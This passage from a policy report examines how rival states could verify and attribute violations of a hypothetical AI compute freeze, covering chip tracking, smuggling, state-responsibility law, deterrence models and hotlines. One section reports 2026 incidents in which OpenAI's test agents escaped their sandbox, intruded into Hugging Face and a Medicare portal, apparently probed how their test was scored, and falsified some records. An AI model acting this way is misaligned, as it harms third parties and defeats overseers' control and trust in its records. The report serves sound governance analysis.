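A large result may mean that B has chips somewhere A has not looked, or that one of the other figures is wrong. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that Epoch AI based its estimate of world capacity on financial reports and analysts' estimates, since companies often do not publish exact sales. A 5% error in a total of 15 million is 750,000 H100-equivalents, enough for seven clusters of 100,000.

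Smuggling makes the accounts even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end of the range. The high end depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

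Trade statistics can also point to chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third country, so a gap like this gives investigators a lead but doesn't prove smuggling.

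Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that are visible to satellites and that analysts have already found. B would still be reluctant to declare chips that its companies had obtained illegally, so negotiators of an agreement might have to promise that nobody would use a declaration to enforce export rules.

### Checking where chips are

Reuters reported in 2025 that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered likely to reach China (quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*). These devices are useful only until someone finds them or unpacks the chips.

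The Chip Security Act would extend location checks to advanced AI chips sent abroad in general. On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed that bill in early December, so the act was not law. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism. The version that a House committee approved in March gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, which would be too late for a crisis that began soon after the act passed.

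That version allowed periodic inspections as one possible mechanism. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or the operator can move the evidence. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a similar case, in which smugglers who had sent servers to China heard that inspectors were coming and attached copies of the servers' serial numbers to other equipment.

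In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called a bill's proposed requirements for remote chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who sponsored the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

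Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared several ways of checking a chip's location. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, said in an interview that only physical inspections and the signal-delay method described earlier were accurate, secure, repeatable and open to independent checking (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delays did. The simulations concerned smuggling, so they do not show how well either method would work against a state that controlled the data centre and its network.

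On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to install its Fleet Intelligence tracking software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to use it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. It also cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

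Locating a chip to within 20 miles is usually enough to tell which country it is in, but not which building. A circle with that radius covers about 3,250 square kilometres. Imaging the whole circle once would cost about $49,000 at roughly $15 per square kilometre, the lowest commercial price that the Federation of American Scientists gives. A government could easily afford that, but its analysts would still have to pick out the right building.

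These checks would favour the United States in an agreement with China. American law can apply to chips that American companies export, and the records go to Nvidia and American officials. The checks would give China no information about chips inside the United States, and they would not cover chips that Huawei makes. China might reasonably regard the software as intelligence gathering, and its companies might disconnect tracked chips during a crisis for that reason alone. The United States would then have to decide whether chips had stopped reporting because of a violation, a broken connection or a precaution.

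### Small sites and rented chips

The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier examples would be hard to find from overhead. If its chips were comparable to H100s, the ratios above suggest that the site would need 9 to 21 MW. The Federation of American Scientists study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack distinctive outdoor equipment. Some larger clusters would also be hard to find. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious external cooling fans.

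B could also divide a larger run among several such sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might work together on one large run, so monitors may have to watch fairly small data centres. Connecting the sites would slow training and leave other traces, such as heavy traffic between them and more staff who know about the project. Satellites would be little help in finding these traces, but an informant or an intercepted message might reveal them.

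A may know exactly where rented chips are but not who is using them. The fifth-largest site by power in Epoch AI's data is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Images can reveal its size, but Epoch AI says that analysts often do not know who uses a data centre or how much of it each customer uses. Location software has the same limitation. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use chips abroad without importing any.

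In the hypothetical freeze, A could ask State C or its data-centre operators for customer records without needing B's consent. If A is the United States, it may already have some of them. Rules that the Commerce Department tightened in November 2026 require licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Operators can also need a licence to start serving such companies with covered chips they already have. They therefore have a reason to find out where large customers are based. A customer that rents through a local reseller would be harder to identify, and even an accurate customer list would not show what the customers were computing.

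### One day and thirty days

The table below applies this evidence to the freeze. It assumes A has a government's satellites and intelligence but no inspectors in B. The entries are judgements, not published estimates.

| Question | After 24 hours | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Is a known large site running? | Probably, if the sky is clear | Yes, with repeated images |
| How many chips does it have? | A wide range, if analysts studied it beforehand | A narrower range, if A learns which chips B bought |
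| Is it training or serving a model? | No | No, without an informant or data from inside |
| Does B have small undeclared sites? | Only those A already knew about | Perhaps a few more, from informants or shipment records |
| Are B's firms renting chips in C? | Only if C's operators or the chip supplier already share records | Probably, if they rent directly and C cooperates |

Customs and sales data would add little in either period. Epoch AI published its analysis of the Malaysian trade figures for 2024–25 in September 2026, more than eight months after the end of 2025. A government might get the figures sooner, but it would still have to investigate the discrepancies.

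According to the Federation of American Scientists, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so B could not build a large new one during the freeze. If A had mapped B's large sites the week before the crisis, its map would still be nearly complete on day 30. The main exceptions would be buildings that were almost ready. One building at Horinger was still unfinished in an image from May 2026 but was running by mid-August. By then, Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site had risen from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

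## Establishing who is responsible for a violation

On day ten of the freeze, State B's analysts conclude that someone is training a model above the limit at a data centre in State C. An informant tells them that the customer is a company from State A. If the informant is right, A's government may have ordered the run, or the company may have acted alone. But someone from another country may also have rented the chips in the company's name.

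### Four findings behind one accusation

If B accuses A of breaking the freeze, it is asserting four things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence that could support it | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited run took place | Power readings, missing chip-hours, failed reruns | The alarm was false, or the run was below the limit |
| It took place at this site | Inspections, location checks, network records | The site did only part of the work |
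| This company operated it | Customer accounts, payments, login records | A reseller or a stolen account hides the real customer |
| This state is legally responsible | Orders, contracts, official statements | The company acted alone |

Each finding depends on the ones above it, so doubts accumulate. If B is 90% confident in each of the four findings, assuming the earlier ones are true, it can be only about 66% confident that A is responsible (0.9⁴). Evidence for the later findings is also harder to get. Sensors and inspectors may show that a run took place and where, but companies in C hold the customer records. If A's government gave an order, the proof is probably in its own files.

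Some responses don't require all four findings. C can cut off the power once it knows which building the run is in, whoever the customer is. Only a penalty against A requires B to show that A is legally responsible.

### When a state answers for a company

The usual rules on state responsibility come from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. International courts often treat the articles as a statement of customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations.

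Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey orders. If an army laboratory in A ignored its government and finished a prohibited run, A would still have broken the freeze.

Under Article 8, the conduct of private people and groups counts as a state's if they are "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state, in the wording given by the International Committee of the Red Cross's *International Law Commission Report*. Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which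 the abuses occurred. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test for organised armed groups in 1999, but the International Court of Justice kept to its stricter test in 2007. Under the stricter test, A would be responsible for a company's training run if it ordered the company to finish the run, but not if it only gave the company subsidies and military contracts.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran, but it held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it.

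For the company from A that is training a model in C, the result depends on what A's government did:

- A's defence ministry rents the chips in the company's name and its own staff run the job. A is responsible because a ministry is a state organ.
- A's government secretly tells the company to continue. A is responsible under Article 8, but B has to prove that the instruction existed, perhaps with an intercepted message or a witness.
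- The company acts alone. When A's government finds out, it defends the run as a national project and orders the company to complete it. A has probably adopted the run as its own. Merely praising the company would probably not be enough.
- The company acts alone, and A's government orders it to stop. The run does not count as A's conduct.

C could be responsible too. According to United Nations commentary on Articles 16 and 17, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible only for the help it gave, while a state that directs and controls the other is responsible for the act itself. In both cases, C is responsible only if its government knew the circumstances. If a private data centre rented out chips and C's government knew nothing about the job, C would not be responsible on this basis.

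Under these rules, a company acting alone could break the limit without any state being responsible. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring each state to prevent prohibited runs by its companies, at home and abroad. A state's failure to act can be a wrongful act, so B would then only have to show that A had neglected its duty, for example by doing nothing after a warning. The Outer Space Treaty goes further and makes states responsible for their national activities in space even when private companies carry them out.

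Such a rule would make it easier to hold a state responsible, but governments might hesitate to answer for work they cannot see. They would need domestic laws that require companies to report that work to them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the United States and China would need such reporting systems before they could notify each other of serious AI incidents.

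### How long it took to identify an operator in 2026

Two unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how long it can take to trace an AI system's activity to the company that operates it, although neither intrusion breached a compute limit.

The better documented case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had not yet determined which model powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The intrusion was therefore public before anyone had traced it to OpenAI.

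OpenAI did not initially know that it was responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the intrusion. It also told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. Simon Willison's blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

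Investigators identified the probable operator nine days after the attack began by comparing records from both companies. OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had acted on earlier signs. On 27 June, staff had traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and they shut it down, but testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

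The first public account named the right company but was less reliable about other details. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and wrote that the agents had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. It also called one of the models "pre-release", then said a week later that it was a research prototype it had never planned to release. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. Such revisions are normal in an investigation, but during a military confrontation a rival might take them as evidence of a cover-up.

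### What outside investigators could check

METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out its investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It published the results on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. OpenAI released its own technical report the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 91 and 37 pages.

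Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They obtained more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they examined contained small passages that OpenAI's agents had falsified. A state that wanted to hide a training run would have more reason to falsify records and more time to do it well.

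OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, choosing the dates and excluding OpenAI's own investigation and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. It could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR also acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in when making some editorial decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. They wanted access comparable to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aircraft accidents, and suggested that legislation might have to require it.

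METR recommends starting with a narrow investigation that can establish basic facts quickly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A thorough investigation would require complete records, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. In a 30-day freeze, only the narrow investigation is likely to finish in time.

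### The Medicare portal

The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, at least six weeks later. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after the discovery and 84 days after the access.

A secret training run would probably be more like the Medicare case than the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was the victim, and its records helped to identify the operator. A training run in a rented data centre has no obvious victim, and the data centre's owner receives its rent and may see nothing unusual.

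OpenAI also cooperated with Hugging Face and admitted its role within a day of discovering it. A company that had broken an international limit might face penalties for admitting it, and its government might forbid it from doing so. Nine days is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one. By the earlier estimates, a run on 200,000 chips would reach the ceiling in 14 days.

By identifying OpenAI, investigators established only which company operated the agents. OpenAI says the activity was an unintended result of its models trying to solve the test. If that is correct, Article 8 would not make the United States responsible, because no American official instructed or controlled the intrusion.

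### Bodies that establish facts and bodies that assign blame

Governments have often found it easier to let an international body establish facts than name a culprit. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent a monitoring mission to Ukraine after its Permanent Council adopted Decision 1117 on 21 March 2014. The decision needed the consent of every participating state, including Russia and Ukraine. The monitors' mandate was to gather information and to establish and report facts about specific incidents. It did not include deciding who was responsible for a ceasefire violation.

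The monitors could report how many explosions they had heard or which direction a shell had come from. Readers could often work out who had probably fired it, but the mission did not have to make the accusation. This restraint made it easier for Russia to accept the mission, but Russia still blocked an extension of the mandate in March 2022, after its full-scale invasion.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has separated establishing that a violation occurred from identifying who was responsible. In 2014 it set up a fact-finding mission to determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria, but not who. A joint body with the United Nations identified perpetrators from 2015, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24, with Russia and Syria opposed, to have the organisation identify perpetrators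 itself, and the OPCW created the Investigation and Identification Team to do so.

The attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018 shows how much longer it can take to identify who is responsible for a violation than to confirm that one occurred. The fact-finding mission concluded in its final report in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The identification team did not attribute the attack to the Syrian air force until January 2023, nearly five years after it happened. Part of that delay was political, since the team did not exist at the time of the attack.

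Member states of the OPCW could outvote those who objected and give the organisation the power to assign blame. A and B could not do this in a two-party freeze, because each would have to consent. They might agree to let inspectors report whether a run took place, where it happened and which customer account paid for it. They would probably still decide for themselves whether a government was responsible.

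### How uncertain attribution affects deterrence

A mistaken judgement could punish an innocent state, and a reluctance to judge could encourage cheating. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, analyse this problem with a model designed for cyberattacks. They distinguish three mistakes, each of which has happened:

- A false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The supposed attackers were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch.
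- A detection failure. Iran spent more than a year blaming faulty parts, incompetence and sabotage for damage that the Stuxnet computer worm was doing to its centrifuges.
- Misidentification. In 1998 American investigators attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq and sent a team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions appeared to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

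In the model, several potential attackers face one defender. An attacker gains x from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates, so it attacks only if x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. The defender gains y from retaliating, but a mistake costs it 1. It retaliates against a suspect when

β > 1 − y

where β is the probability that the suspect is guilty. If y is 0.25, the defender needs to be more than 75% sure.

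With two equally placed suspects and no false alarms, the probability that the first is guilty is

β₁ = (p₁ × π₁) ÷ (p₁ × π₁ + p₂ × π₂)

Here p is how often each suspect attacks when it has the chance, and π is how often its attacks produce the evidence the defender found. The formula shows that if one suspect attacks more often, the others look less guilty. They can then expect less retaliation, so they attack more often as well.

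### When better detection does harm

In the model, detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. The table applies their numbers to the freeze, with B as the defender and A and a fourth country, State D, as the suspects. It lists the probability of each kind of evidence after a prohibited run.

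| | No evidence | Evidence that suggests A | Evidence that suggests D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by A, original monitoring | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Run by A, improved detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Run by D, in both cases | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the original monitoring, A cheats in 80% of the cases where it can, and D in 50%. When the evidence points to A, the probability that A is guilty is 76%, just above B's threshold of 75% for retaliating. Only cheating by D can produce evidence that points to D. B therefore retaliates in both cases, which deters both states from cheating when they have little to gain.

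The improved system detects every run by A, but a third of those runs now look like D's. Evidence that points to D is therefore weaker, and D would be guilty in only 38% of such cases if both states behaved as before. B stops retaliating against D, and D begins to cheat at every opportunity. D's runs then account for more of the evidence that points to A, so the probability that A is guilty falls to 62%. B stops retaliating against A too, and both states end up cheating at every opportunity, compared with an average of 65% of opportunities before the improvement.

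The numbers are invented, and most improvements in detection do not have this effect. A new sensor that detects more violations strengthens deterrence if it identifies culprits as reliably as the old one did. Reducing false alarms also strengthens deterrence. The danger comes from detecting more violations that investigators struggle to attribute. Power meters in C's data centres could create this danger if they revealed training runs but not which tenant was responsible. C could reduce it by keeping reliable customer records alongside the meter readings.

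Seeking more certainty can also backfire. Suppose American investigators discover a fragment of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack that contains it is certainly North Korean, but an attack from a North Korean server without it now looks more like a false alarm. In another numerical example, the defender becomes less willing to retaliate in such cases, and the rate of attacks rises from 25% to 33%. Investigators of a training run could make the same mistake if they came to expect a signed customer record and treated its absence as a sign of innocence.

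A violator can also imitate someone else. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. The model predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate states already under suspicion whose attacks are easy to recognise. In the freeze, a company from D might rent chips through a reseller in A, because B already expects A to cheat.

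### Accusing early or waiting for evidence

In the model, the defender receives its evidence all at once and decides immediately, so it cannot show how long B should wait. It can show how much evidence different responses require. Baliga and colleagues extend it to several forms of retaliation, where a mistake costs z instead of 1. The threshold is then

β > 1 − y ÷ z

Suppose that each response would bring B a benefit of 1 whether or not A was guilty, but would also harm B if A was innocent. If that harm would be 1.1 for asking C to preserve its customer records, B should ask once it is 9% sure that A is guilty. If the harm would be 4 for a public accusation and 20 for leaving the freeze, B should be 75% sure before doing the first and 95% sure before doing the second. These harm figures are also invented, but a mobilisation would raise the last two, because an innocent government might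 take the accusation as a pretext for war.

Early attributions have been wrong in both directions. In 1998, investigators blamed a state for something teenagers had done. In 2016, the first suspect in the hacking of the Democratic National Committee was a lone Romanian hacker, but American authorities later attributed it to Russian security agencies. Anyone who blamed a government in the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery would have been guessing.

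Waiting is also risky. If B says nothing until it knows who ordered the run, the company may finish the model and copy it abroad, logs may disappear, and other companies may conclude that nobody is enforcing the freeze. A public accusation might also pressure C to act if private requests have failed.

B can avoid some of these problems by acting on each finding as soon as it has enough evidence. It could ask C to stop the run and preserve the records as soon as it knew where the run was taking place. If C refused, B could publish the evidence of the run without naming a culprit, much as Hugging Face did on 16 July. B would accuse a company only after tracing the account, and would accuse A's government only with evidence that it had ordered the run, adopted it as its own or failed to act on a warning.

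In the model, adding a milder form of retaliation can weaken deterrence, because the defender may be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one. Under this approach, A could come to expect that any violation would bring only a request for records. The same objection applies to Daley's proposal for graduated penalties. It is weaker if the early steps only stop the run and protect evidence, and B still imposes the full penalty once it has confirmed who was responsible.

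B would have to commit to that penalty before the freeze began. In the model, a defender that can commit in advance deters every attacker at least as well as one that decides afterwards. The best commitment can mean retaliating less after ambiguous evidence. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three economists recommend that the United States retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it is not. They warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that answering every attack with force risks punishing the wrong party and escalating the conflict.

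A long investigation makes such a commitment harder to keep. If B confirmed A's responsibility three months after the freeze expired, the crisis might be over, and B might prefer to preserve the calm than impose a penalty. A could anticipate this when deciding whether to cheat. The parties could make the penalty harder to abandon by writing it into the agreement, for example by requiring extra inspections of A's data centres in any later freeze.

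## Direct lines between governments and militaries

Before State B can penalise State A for breaking the freeze, it has to tell A what it has found and hear A's answer. Rival governments have built direct channels for such exchanges between leaders, duty officers and military commanders. The older channels carry messages about missiles, ships and aircraft, and were not designed to carry evidence about a training run.

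### The leaders' line of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a faster link, which opened on 30 August. The memorandum provided for teleprinters, which type out text sent over a wire, rather than the red telephone people often picture. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government agreed to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

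Written messages gave translators time to work and left both sides with the same record. A written offer could have prevented the confusion over how many inspections Arthur Dean had proposed in the test-ban talks.

The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of their direct line in June 1967, when Israel was at war with its Arab neighbours. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Two days later, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

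### Centres for routine notifications

Most official warnings are too minor to need a president's attention. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in April 1988. The American centre, in the State Department, is staffed around the clock. Its staff send and receive messages, such as advance notice of a missile test, in standard formats.

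Under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in 12 years, or nearly six a day. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending the treaty's notifications. It said it would still announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement, so the link between the two governments outlasted much of the cooperation it supported.

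A compute freeze would produce similar traffic. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips has nearly 50 breakdowns a day. B could report them in one daily notice so that A did not mistake the resulting gaps for cheating. The centres could also handle the six false alarms expected from daily checks at 200 sites over 30 days. If these went to a president instead, a routine query might look like an ultimatum.

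In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for warnings about cyber incidents. This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for a channel on AI incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the channel to tell Russia to stop interfering in the American presidential election, and Russia denied interfering. The accusation arrived quickly, but neither side could use the channel to test the other's claim.

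### Links between military commands

Military lines connect officers who control forces near each other. In 2015, for example, American and Russian commanders set up a line to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008, and India and Pakistan have a line between their heads of military operations.

The United States and China also hold regular meetings under a 1998 maritime safety agreement. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to review how ships and aircraft had behaved during encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Such meetings can settle rules and introduce officers to one another, but they don't ensure that anyone is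 available to answer a call at night.

### Whether hotlines prevent escalation

It is hard to show that these lines make war less likely. Historians can read the messages of 1967 and see how quickly each leader replied, but they cannot know how the crisis would have gone without the line. Statistical comparisons of rivals with and without hotlines can mislead because governments install hotlines when they fear war with each other, so pairs with hotlines may have more crises even if the lines help. Comparing the years before and after 1963 doesn't isolate the hotline's effect either, since spy satellites and the first arms control agreements arrived in the same decade.

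The case for hotlines therefore rests mostly on individual episodes, and the *Liberty* message is one of the better ones. Johnson gave up nothing by offering his assurance, so Kosygin had little reason to believe it on its own, but Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could watch where the aircraft went. A direct line can speed up verification but can't replace it. If B tells A during the freeze that a busy cluster is only serving customers, A has no comparable way to check unless it already has sensors or inspectors there.

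Chinese officials and scholars have objected that a reliable crisis line would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. A hotline could also encourage risk-taking during a freeze if a company's government expected to explain away any violation by telephone. This effect would be as hard to measure as the benefit.

### Why calls go unanswered

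A bulldozer in Denmark once accidentally cut the 1963 cable, and a farmer in Finland once ploughed through it. Backup routes deal with most such failures. Operators also test the line every hour, so if the tests keep succeeding but a real message gets no reply, the sender knows that the other side has received it and is not answering.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people on board. American diplomats tried to reach Chinese officials but waited about 12 hours for a substantive response. China held the crew for 11 days. The two presidents had agreed to a direct line three years earlier, so missing equipment does not explain the delay. China's leaders may have been waiting for a reliable account from their navy, or may have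 wanted to agree on a position before speaking to anyone.

The refusal in 2023 was more explicit. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defence ministry said a few days later that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing still allowed diplomatic contact, and the two countries' top diplomats met in Munich that month.

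China has also suspended regular military talks in protest. The maritime safety meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk about AI regularly. Regular contact would help officials who don't know whom to call or what the other side means by a term. It would not help much if one side deliberately refused to talk, since China suspended the maritime meetings even though they were regular.

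During the freeze, A could not safely treat every silence from B as an admission, because B might be angry about something else or still questioning the company. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so if another government had called Washington in the first week, nobody there would have known whose agents were responsible. The parties could reduce this ambiguity by requiring B to acknowledge a message within an hour and giving it longer to investigate. If the line was working and B did not acknowledge a message, A would then know that B had chosen not to talk, but not why.

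### The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents

On 20 September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). China did not immediately endorse the proposal publicly. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* also reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer excluded export controls on advanced chips from the AI talks.

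The two governments announced an agreement at the end of the visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each side's version. Both versions announce a dialogue and a channel for incidents, but the American one refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents" where the Chinese one has "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The American version also schedules another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version says "in November 2026".

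The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing kept its own term and replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference probably matters little as long as both sides mean the same technology. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an AI agent could break into a power company without being that capable. An operating manual for the channel would have to state that the channel covers ordinary AI as well.

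Economic officials are in charge of the dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead it and had already held a first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics. A Chinese spokesman welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

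In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods could help both sides describe a dangerous model in the same terms, but it would not give either side access to the other's data centres.

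Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI, and Washington had not published its own when NDTV reported on the meeting. Xi told Trump that their countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted by Rediff (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

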